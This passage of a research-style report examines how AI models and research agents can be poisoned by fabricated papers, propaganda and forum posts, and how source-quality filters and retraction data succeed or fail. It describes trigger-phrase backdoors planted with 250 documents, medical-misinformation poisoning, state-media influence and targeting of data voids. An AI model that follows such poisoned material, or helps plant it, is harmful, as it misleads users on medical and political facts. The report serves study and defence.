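The agents still used the altered data in 60 of the 150 audited runs. In 13 of those 60, the report included false material along with a warning. In the other 47, the agent either identified the tampering or left out the false results. A scientist who read only the summary of one of the 13 reports could still get a wrong number from it.

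Disagreement with other datasets was most strongly associated with a high risk rating, followed by odd statistics. The agents produced both the five separate ratings and the overall one, so these associations show how they weighed their own checks, not which check would catch the most attacks if used alone.

Genuine data on every topic was available online, which also made the comparison with other datasets easier. If the owner of the supplement company uploaded invented patient data for the migraine powder, an agent would have no genuine trial of the powder to compare it with. Two papers by the owner would already cite the data. The audit might still reveal strange statistics or the lack of any independent use.

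The audit advised against using a genuine dataset in only three cases, or 2 per cent, and each of those datasets had real anomalies. But the attack did not change in response to the audit, and Gyevnár and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would require further defences.

### 250 documents in the training data

The best-known result on training comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Models trained on their poisoned documents produced gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

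They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models normally learn from more text, so the poisoned share of the data shrinks as models grow:

share = N × L / D

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

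Poisoning with 250 documents worked about equally well at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model should have been much harder to poison. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended training with increases of more than 200.

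A second backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. Its success also depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They call earlier findings on that question inconclusive and say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

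In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues studied poisoning with false claims instead of a trigger phrase. They replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. They still scored as well as unpoisoned models on the usual medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

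According to the technology site TechSpot, more than 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at that level of poisoning. Some of those errors would presumably have occurred anyway. The site also quotes an estimate by Alber and colleagues that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, costing less than 100 dollars to generate. The model learned from 2 trillion tokens, and 0.001 per cent of that is 20 million, or 500 tokens per article. The estimate assumes that an attacker needs more documents as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues found that this was not true of attacks using trigger phrases, but they did not test attacks that implant false beliefs.

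Alber and colleagues also proposed checking models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Gyevnár and colleagues object that such graphs are built from the literature, so false papers could eventually corrupt them too.

### Comparing 250 documents with 1,655 papers

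The 1,655 fabricated papers on Zenodo seem more than enough to poison a model if the number of documents is what matters, but too few if their share of the training data is. They are more than six times as many as the 250 documents that created a backdoor. If each paper had 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the batch would contain about 8.3 million tokens, or 0.00014 per cent of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's main training corpus. That is about a seventh of the share that Alber and colleagues used.

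Neither comparison is a good guide. A model that learns to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase hasn't reversed any factual claim it would otherwise make. The phrase is also unlikely to appear in ordinary text, so nothing in the rest of the corpus contradicts the link between the phrase and the gibberish. A false claim about migraine treatment, however, has to compete with thousands of accurate texts. The brand name of an obscure powder is more like a trigger phrase in this respect, because almost nobody else has written about it.

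The poisoned documents also all trained the model in the same behaviour, whereas the Zenodo papers are unlikely to all make the same claim, because they appeared under the names of a materials journal and a computing journal. The Zenodo papers may never enter a training corpus. Olmo 3's crawl of academic PDFs ended in December 2024, more than a year before most of them went online. Later crawls might miss them because Zenodo has hidden the pages, or a filter might remove them after they are collected.

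In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

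That is about 25 times the number of documents that created a backdoor, but the experiments are too different for the ratio to mean much. The model saw the 6,400 documents after its main training, which probably made them more influential than papers scattered among the trillions of other tokens in an ordinary corpus.

Waight and colleagues also found that 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched state-coordinated media, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share rose as high as 24 per cent. A government that controls its country's newspapers can supply much of the training text about its leaders. An author who uploads fabricated papers could supply a similar share only on a subject with very little other text.

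### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

Most public concern about poisoning has focused on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. This tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

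A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, as The Decoder reported. NewsGuard found that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the result as being about training, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages found by searching.

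The network's tiny audience is part of the evidence for grooming. The Decoder noted that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is hard to explain if its owners want human readers. But they might be trying to influence ordinary search engines or impress whoever pays them.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's result. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its scoring method, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

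Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support disinformation. Most of the others expressed some doubt about the claim, but about a third of them presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, and only one explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because the questions concerned data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage, and not because anyone had groomed the models.

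Their data fit this explanation for the citations but not for most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, or 13.5 per cent of its own answers, and it never cited a Pravda site. Its answers to the same question also varied much more than those of the other chatbots. It may have been guessing, repeating something from its training data, or using a page that it didn't cite. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models made things up, but they think this less likely because different chatbots supported the same false claims.

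The two explanations can also both be true, since a data void explains why a chatbot finds a page, while grooming concerns why somebody put the page there. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe websites until AI systems repeat it, because no reliable source has covered it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would be more selective. Their argument about the network's strategy is reasonable, but a network that publishes so widely will fill some voids even if it isn't targeting them.

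### Propaganda in training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, found only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024. The chatbots that NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tested a few months later could hardly have learned much from those articles, so the tests provide little evidence about training on Pravda pages. The chatbots might still have learned the same stories from the outlets that the network copies.

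By November 2025 the number had risen to about 40,000. DFRLab thinks this will almost certainly skew future models, but each monthly release of Common Crawl contains around 2 billion pages, and developers filter them. Nobody could check for an effect in Llama 3.1 405B Base, the large open model that DFRLab used, because its training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

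DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also completed a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. This is good evidence that the model had memorised both texts, but it doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would present the laboratories as real when asked about them.

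Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the material that DFRLab tried. Many archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were empty because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Propaganda or a fabricated paper can therefore be in a public crawl without getting into a model.

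DFRLab also overstates the result on 250 documents, claiming that so few can compromise the answers of large and highly capable models and that only full retraining can fix the damage. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and found that more training on clean text weakened the German backdoor.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi looked for Russian propaganda in Nemotron, a training corpus from the chipmaker Nvidia. The part that Nvidia rated low quality had 2 suspect documents per million, and the part it rated high quality had 30. The exact rates are weak evidence because they come from one count on a personal blog. But a higher rate in the part rated high quality is plausible, because quality classifiers score how a text is written, and a propaganda site can publish fluent news stories.

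### Whether campaigns have used scholarly channels

DFRLab and Alyukov and colleagues studied Russian and Chinese campaigns that used news-style websites and press releases. Neither group describes a campaign that planted papers, DOIs or research datasets to influence AI systems. Gyevnár and colleagues call their own scenario "so far unobserved". The bixonimania preprints did reach chatbots' answers, but a researcher planted them as an experiment. The motive behind the 1,655 Zenodo papers is unknown, and selling publications would explain them at least as well as an attack on AI. A campaign, particularly a small one, could still have gone unnoticed.

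The closest case is an experiment involving supplements and a discussion forum. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that agents that run many searches and write long reports often returned to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia pages, which almost anyone can add to. The researchers simulated additions to these pages without changing the live web. In one test, on questions about high-risk supplements, an addition to a single page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10 per cent of the time.

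After an early version of the study became public, several online communities reported that people had been targeting them with material meant to manipulate AI answers. One was a Reddit forum on medical supplements, which changed its moderation practices in response. These reports show that people are attempting this, but not how often they succeed.

Someone selling a migraine powder can write a forum comment faster than a paper, and AI agents may already be reading the thread. A paper has the advantage when a user or an agent accepts only research as evidence. Companies have exploited that preference in human readers by ghostwriting studies of drugs and pesticides. Some of those studies were widely cited, so AI systems may be learning from them or retrieving them today, although the studies were written to persuade doctors and regulators.

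## Source-quality filters and what they miss

A source-quality filter is any rule, list or model that removes, down-ranks or labels documents according to how trustworthy their source seems. Some filters rate the journal, while others rate the individual paper or its wording. A company that used a blocklist of journals would keep the migraine paper, because no journal published it. Allowing only journals on an approved list would exclude the paper, but also every legitimate preprint.

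| Filter | What it examines | What it produces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, such as Beall's or Cabells' | The journal's or publisher's name | Journals to avoid | Keeps a new or renamed journal |
| Allowlist, such as DOAJ or Scopus | The journal's policies and past issues | Approved journals | Drops sound journals that never applied |
| Retraction feed | Notices on publishers' websites | A mark on individual papers | Keeps bad papers that nobody has retracted |
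| Text screener | The words of the paper | Papers for a person to check | Keeps fluent fabrications |
| Wikipedia's tools | The references in an article | Warnings for volunteer editors | Has no effect until an editor acts |

### Lists of journals

Jeffrey Beall, then a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, kept the best-known blocklist until January 2017, when it went offline. Other people have since posted copies anonymously. Cabells, a company that sells information about journals, gives only its subscribers the reasons for each entry on its blocklist. A program that uses such a list compares a journal's name or ISSN with the entries and drops any match.

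OpenAlex argues on its help page that no authoritative list of predatory journals exists and that a publisher on a blocklist can simply rebrand. It prefers allowlists, which include only what someone has approved. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) and Scopus work this way. An approved journal can still deteriorate, and Scopus had listed more than half of the journals in which the Indian business ARDA sold publication.

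In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested both kinds of list by sending versions of a fake, fatally flawed paper to hundreds of fee-charging journals. Of the publishers that reached a decision, 82 per cent of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, as did 45 per cent of those in the DOAJ. Beall's list did point to worse publishers, but nearly a fifth of them rejected the paper. The DOAJ has since tightened its criteria, so its figure is out of date. Journals owned by Sage, Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer also accepted the paper, which is a reason not to approve journals based on their publisher's reputation.

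Even a complete blocklist would let some claims from predatory journals through. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* describes a study of 6,302 articles from such journals, in which 157 systematic reviews cited 120 of the articles. Of those reviews, 137 were in reputable journals, so a filter that worked by journal would keep them.

Wikipedia's volunteers have built tools that warn editors about doubtful sources. One script colours links to such sources when an editor views an article, CiteWatch lists citations to questionable journals, and a bot tags references to retracted papers. These tools can confuse journals with similar names. A false match does little harm if an editor checks it, but an AI developer filtering millions of papers has nobody to check each match.

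### Retraction data

A retraction feed can catch a bad paper in a good journal. Retraction Watch collects notices from publishers' websites and updates its database every working day, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*. A filter looks up each paper's DOI in that database and removes or marks the paper if it finds a match. By February 2026 the database held more than 63,000 retracted articles (TUHH University Library, 2026). The database covers corrections and expressions of concern less fully.

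Publishers' own reports are a poor substitute for the Retraction Watch database. When Crossref bought the database in September 2023, publishers had reported about 14,000 retractions to Crossref, and Retraction Watch had collected about 43,000. Crossref put the combined total, without duplicates, at around 50,000. A program that relied on publishers' reports would have missed roughly 36,000 retractions, or 72 per cent.

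Indexes also disagree about which papers journals have retracted. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 databases on 85,392 items that at least one of them listed as retracted. It found low agreement even though it looked only at items that each database covered. NISO's *Indexing Retracted Literature* (2024) reports that open databases such as OpenAlex hold more retracted work than selective ones such as PubMed and Scopus. Part of that gap may come from wrong labels in Scopus and two other databases.

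Retraction data can also flag papers that were never retracted. OpenAlex marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern, according to *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, 2024), which announced the fix. The data from Crossref was accurate, but OpenAlex had combined several kinds of notice into one yes-or-no field. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* points out that the mistake also affected users of other services that draw on OpenAlex. Any tool that used that field to delete papers would have deleted some that had only been corrected.

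The absence of a retraction is better evidence of a paper's reliability at some publishers than at others. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports rates at ten large publishers ranging from 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. This eighty-fold difference partly reflects the thousands of paper-mill articles Hindawi published, but it probably also reflects how hard each publisher looked for problems and how willing it was to retract.

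Journals can also retract papers in large batches. RetractBASE, an open database of retracted and withdrawn work, recorded 24 retractions at Elsevier's journal *Heliyon* in 2024 and a mass retraction of 620 articles in 2025. A corpus builder who checked the journal for retractions at the end of 2024 would have kept nearly all of those 620.

### Suspicious phrases

The Problematic Paper Screener looks for signs of fraud that nobody has reported yet. Its best-known detector searches for tortured phrases, such as "profound learning" for "deep learning", which appear when somebody disguises copied text with synonym software. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, reports that the detector checks about 130 million articles in the Dimensions database for more than 7,000 suspect expressions. People then assess the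 flagged papers, which matters because an article about tortured phrases will also contain them.

The method is accurate when a paper contains two or more such phrases. CNRS News reported that reassessment confirmed plagiarism in at least 98 per cent of those papers. But the Screener found only about 1,500 of them among nearly 6 million papers from 2021. A French presentation, *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de fake science*, later put the rate of problematic papers for that year at 3 in 10,000. Estimates of the share of papers that resemble paper-mill products reach 1.5 or 2 per cent, at least 50 times that rate. The two rates cover different years and different faults, but the Screener evidently catches only a small share of problematic papers.

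Clausse and colleagues compared the Screener with a new program that searches the full text directly. Among Hindawi articles from 2020 to 2022, the new program flagged 2,455, including 1,948 that the Screener had also flagged. The researchers checked 200 results by hand. In 48 of them, the Screener had reported a phrase by mistake, often because the database had mishandled special characters or figures. In another 52, the new program had missed a phrase, partly because it skipped tables, captions and references. These errors in detecting phrases don't show whether a paper was fraudulent.

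Twelve publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, use the tool or its phrase list on manuscripts or published articles, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener* credits the tool with contributing to more than 1,000 retractions. The migraine paper, however, would contain no tortured phrases. The tool's success may also make it less useful in future, since authors can avoid such phrases by having a language model reword the text.

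Repositories screen even less of the text. Zenodo's *AI Usage Notice v1.0* states that Zenodo trains its spam and subject-keyword classifiers only on published metadata, such as titles and descriptions.

### Predicting retractions with Pub-Guard-LLM

A model can learn what retracted papers have in common instead of searching for known phrases. For *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 biomedical articles from PubMed, about a quarter of them retracted. The model's inputs are an article's title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal, along with ratings of the authors' h-indexes, their institutions' average citations and the journal's rank. It predicts whether the article is at risk of retraction and writes an explanation.

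The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged papers that journals had retracted) with recall (the share of retracted papers that the model flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Pub-Guard-LLM scored 68.6 on a general test set and between 75.8 and 82.3 on four sets of cancer articles, for an average of 76.2 across all five. The best of the simpler classifiers averaged 66.9. Removing the reputation ratings, which reflect who wrote a paper and where it appeared, lowered Pub-Guard-LLM's average by almost ten points, to 66.5.

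This reliance on reputation can bias the model. Chen and colleagues compared articles with similar titles and abstracts to see whether the model treated them differently according to reputation. They detected bias against low-ranked journals in 1,011 of 2,192 test articles (46.1 per cent), and none against high-ranked ones. When a rating was missing, the model received the word "null", which the researchers kept because it generally indicated lower quality and improved the predictions. The model could therefore treat first-time authors as suspicious just because they had no record.

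None of the attempted remedies solved the problem. Giving the model related papers cut the detected cases of bias by 81.5 per cent, but the F1 score dropped to 49.9. Having two models argue for and against each paper kept the F1 score at 73.5 and halved the cases of bias against low-ranked journals, but cases of bias against little-known authors and institutions increased.

Pub-Guard-LLM's explanations also call for caution, because they may sound convincing without giving the journal's reason for retracting an article. A larger model wrote the examples used to train Pub-Guard-LLM, and it was told beforehand whether each article had been retracted. For each retracted article, it was instructed to argue firmly for retraction.

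The test set also leaves out full texts, figures and anything outside PubMed. It treats every unretracted article as good, so correctly flagging an undetected paper-mill article would count as an error. It doesn't separate fraud from honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues say that nobody should use the system to accuse researchers or to reject manuscripts automatically.

### Weighting documents by credibility

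A search system can keep doubtful documents but rank them lower. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a forum post has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, while a hospital page has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1. The post would score 0.45 and the hospital page 0.6, so the hospital page would move ahead.

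On a collection of 120 health documents, this weighting raised the average share of suitable results in the top five from 48% to 72%. The experiment assumed that the metadata would identify weak sources. But on Zenodo the depositor writes the metadata, so the migraine paper could receive the same weight as a journal article.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added three false documents for each question, all written by a language model and supporting the same wrong answer. In one version, they gave every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every false document a score of 1. They present this as an upper bound, since a real system would not know in advance which documents were false. In the other version, a model assigned the scores.

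Neither experiment includes a false paper in a respected journal or a true paper from an obscure source, which are the hardest cases for a scholarly filter. A filter that gives each source type a fixed weight would get both wrong.

### What AI literature tools include

OpenAlex deliberately sets no quality bar and likens its rules to arXiv's rather than Web of Science's. It reasons that users can filter out poor work but cannot add good work that the index leaves out. Semantic Scholar covers more than 237 million papers, according to UBC Wiki's *Semantic Scholar*. Semantic Scholar says they come from publishers, data providers and web crawls, as quoted in Santa Clara University's *Semantic Scholar*.

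Other tools build on these two indexes. Elicit searches 138 million papers from OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and PubMed, including preprints and papers in university repositories. On a separate page about its limitations, Elicit acknowledges that it cannot yet judge whether one paper is more trustworthy than another, beyond rough signs such as citations, journal and sample size. It summarises bad studies the same way as good ones. OpenAlex leaves the filtering to its users, but readers of Elicit's summaries may assume that somebody has already filtered the papers.

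Consensus searches more than 400 million papers from the same three sources, according to Anthropic's page about connecting it to Claude. Bentley University's *What is Consensus AI* says Consensus also crawls the scholarly web to fill gaps. Anthropic's page calls the material peer-reviewed literature, but the index includes preprints unless the user excludes them.

Tay (2025) explains in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that, for ordinary questions, Consensus finds about 1,500 papers and ranks them by relevance, citation count, date and the journal's reputation. Tay objects that good journals also publish weak papers and that older positive findings often have more citations than the later studies that refute them. Citations can also be bought. Consensus's medical mode is stricter and would exclude the migraine paper. It covers about 8 million papers and guidelines, including papers from 1,000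 leading medical journals.

Readers can compare what some of the companies say about retracted papers with what testers found. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a June 2025 test that asked questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging.

| Tool | Stated or visible treatment of retracted papers | Test result |
|---|---|---|
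| Ai2 ScholarQA, now part of Asta | No automatic detection or removal | Cited 17 of 21 without a warning |
| Consensus | Now combines Retraction Watch with data from publishers, aggregators and its own crawl | Cited 18 of 21 in June, and 5 after adding the data |
| Elicit | Removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted | Cited 5 of 21 without a warning |
| Scite | Marks them in its ordinary search | Its assistant summarised a marked paper without a warning |

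The Scite result comes from Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Consensus improved a lot between the two tests, but both used the same 21 papers, and other tests found more problems. Labenbacher, Niederer, Hammer and colleagues tested the tools on 15 retracted papers. None of the three research tools, including Consensus, answered all five questions correctly for any paper, while ChatGPT 5 did so for eight. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* also reports that Consensus returned a retracted article with no warning.

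Labenbacher and colleagues assessed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, separately because it specialises in medical literature. The tool had data on only some of the papers. It did well on topic overviews but was poor at recognising retracted articles. An overview without retracted papers therefore doesn't prove that a tool can recognise them, since it may have left them out for another reason.

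All of these tests concern retractions. They give no rate for predatory or paper-mill articles that nobody has retracted.

### Why most removals can be wrong

A filter that catches most bad documents may still remove more good ones than bad ones, because good documents are far more common. Suppose 2 per cent of a collection of 10,000 documents, or 200, are bad. That rate is the upper end of the paper-mill estimate that Chen and colleagues cite for 2022. If the filter catches 90 per cent of the bad documents and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the good ones, it removes 180 bad documents and 490 good ones.

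The filter removes 670 of the 10,000 documents, of which 180 are bad and 490 are good. Only 27 per cent of the removals are correct, and the good documents removed by mistake make up 4.9 per cent of the whole collection. The filter still achieves its main purpose, because only 20 of the remaining 9,330 documents, or about 0.2 per cent, are bad.

In general, if p is the share of bad documents, c the share of them that the filter catches and w the share of good documents that it wrongly removes, then

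correct share of removals = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

bad share of what remains = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − w))

The same filter gives very different results in collections with more bad documents:

| Bad documents before filtering | Removals that are correct | Good work lost, as a share of the collection | Bad documents after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
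| 80% | 99% | 1.0% | 30% |

On a rare topic where 80 per cent of documents are bad, almost every document the filter removes is bad, but so are nearly a third of those it keeps. A developer who measured the filter on the whole corpus would see the 0.2 per cent figure and might never notice this.

The problem is even worse for the migraine powder, because all three papers about it come from its seller. If the filter had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each paper, at least one would get through 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). A chatbot would then have only false information about the powder. The three papers would probably share style and metadata, so a filter that missed one might well miss them all.

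The same arithmetic applies to Pub-Guard-LLM. Journals had retracted 22.4 per cent of the articles in its general test set, where its F1 score was 68.6 per cent. If its precision and recall were equal, it wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the good articles. At the same rates, only about 13 per cent of its flags would be correct in a collection with 2 per cent bad articles. The real figure depends on how precision and recall differ, but a score from a test set with so many retracted papers is a poor guide to performance on an ordinary collection.

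### Who loses from strict filtering

A filter that relies on reputation will wrongly reject more good documents from small journals and unknown authors, so losing the 490 good documents in the example matters more than it would if the filter rejected them at random. If regional journals published 980 of the 9,800 good documents and all 490 rejected documents came from them, the filter would remove half of their good work while still rejecting only 5 per cent of good documents overall.

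OpenAlex objects that traditional indexes sometimes leave out excellent work because it isn't in English or comes from the Global South. It adds that student work, regional research and reports published outside journals can be good enough for many purposes, and that small studies become more useful when researchers combine them. Independent scholars face a similar problem because they have no institution for a filter to rate.

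A model trained on retractions could also learn to rate papers from whole countries as less reliable. Oppenlaender found that authors with Chinese affiliations had the largest share of retractions at every one of the ten publishers. That reflects problems with paper mills, but it isn't evidence against any particular Chinese author.

Elicit's page on its sources describes a study of which databases held 1,249 papers used in international clinical guidelines. OpenAlex had 98.6 per cent of them and missed no high-quality paper. PubMed, a narrower index, had 93.0 per cent and missed nine high-quality papers. That is a modest loss, but guideline writers had already found all these papers, so the sample was less likely to include work that strict indexes exclude.

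Strict filters also delay correct findings. In June 2020, researchers running Britain's RECOVERY trial posted a preprint showing that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill Covid patients. The journal version followed about four weeks later, so a filter that excluded preprints would have hidden one of the most useful results of the pandemic until then.

### Removing, labelling or ranking lower

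Mistakenly labeling a paper does less damage than mistakenly removing it, because readers can still see the paper and judge the warning. Labeling also keeps retracted papers available to people who study fraud or the history of a field. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude retracted papers or mark them clearly, and that marking them may work better for general chatbots.

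The main weakness of labels is that AI answers often omit them. Tay found that Scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant retrieved correctly labelled records, then summarised the papers without mentioning the retraction. A third tool, Undermind, mentioned the retraction only when the title in its metadata contained the word "RETRACTED". Several chatbots overlooked even a bold stamp across every page of an uploaded PDF unless Tay asked about it.

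Tay therefore recommends removing retracted papers from search results by default, as Scopus AI does, with an option to include them. If a tool does use a retracted paper, ordinary code should add the retraction label to the citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the language model. The tool should also look up the DOI of any PDF that a user uploads to check for a retraction.

Removing retracted papers works because a journal has already made a decision about them. A low-ranked journal or an unknown author is much weaker evidence against a paper, and removing papers on that basis would repeat the biases that Chen and colleagues measured. Ranking such papers lower keeps them available when nothing better exists, which helps both early findings and fabricated ones. If every paper on the migraine powder has the same low weight, the weighting doesn't change their order, and the chatbot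 still receives them. To prevent this, a system would need to tell the user it found no reliable research when no paper reaches a minimum score, or to check the data itself, as in the provenance audit that Gyevnár and colleagues tested.
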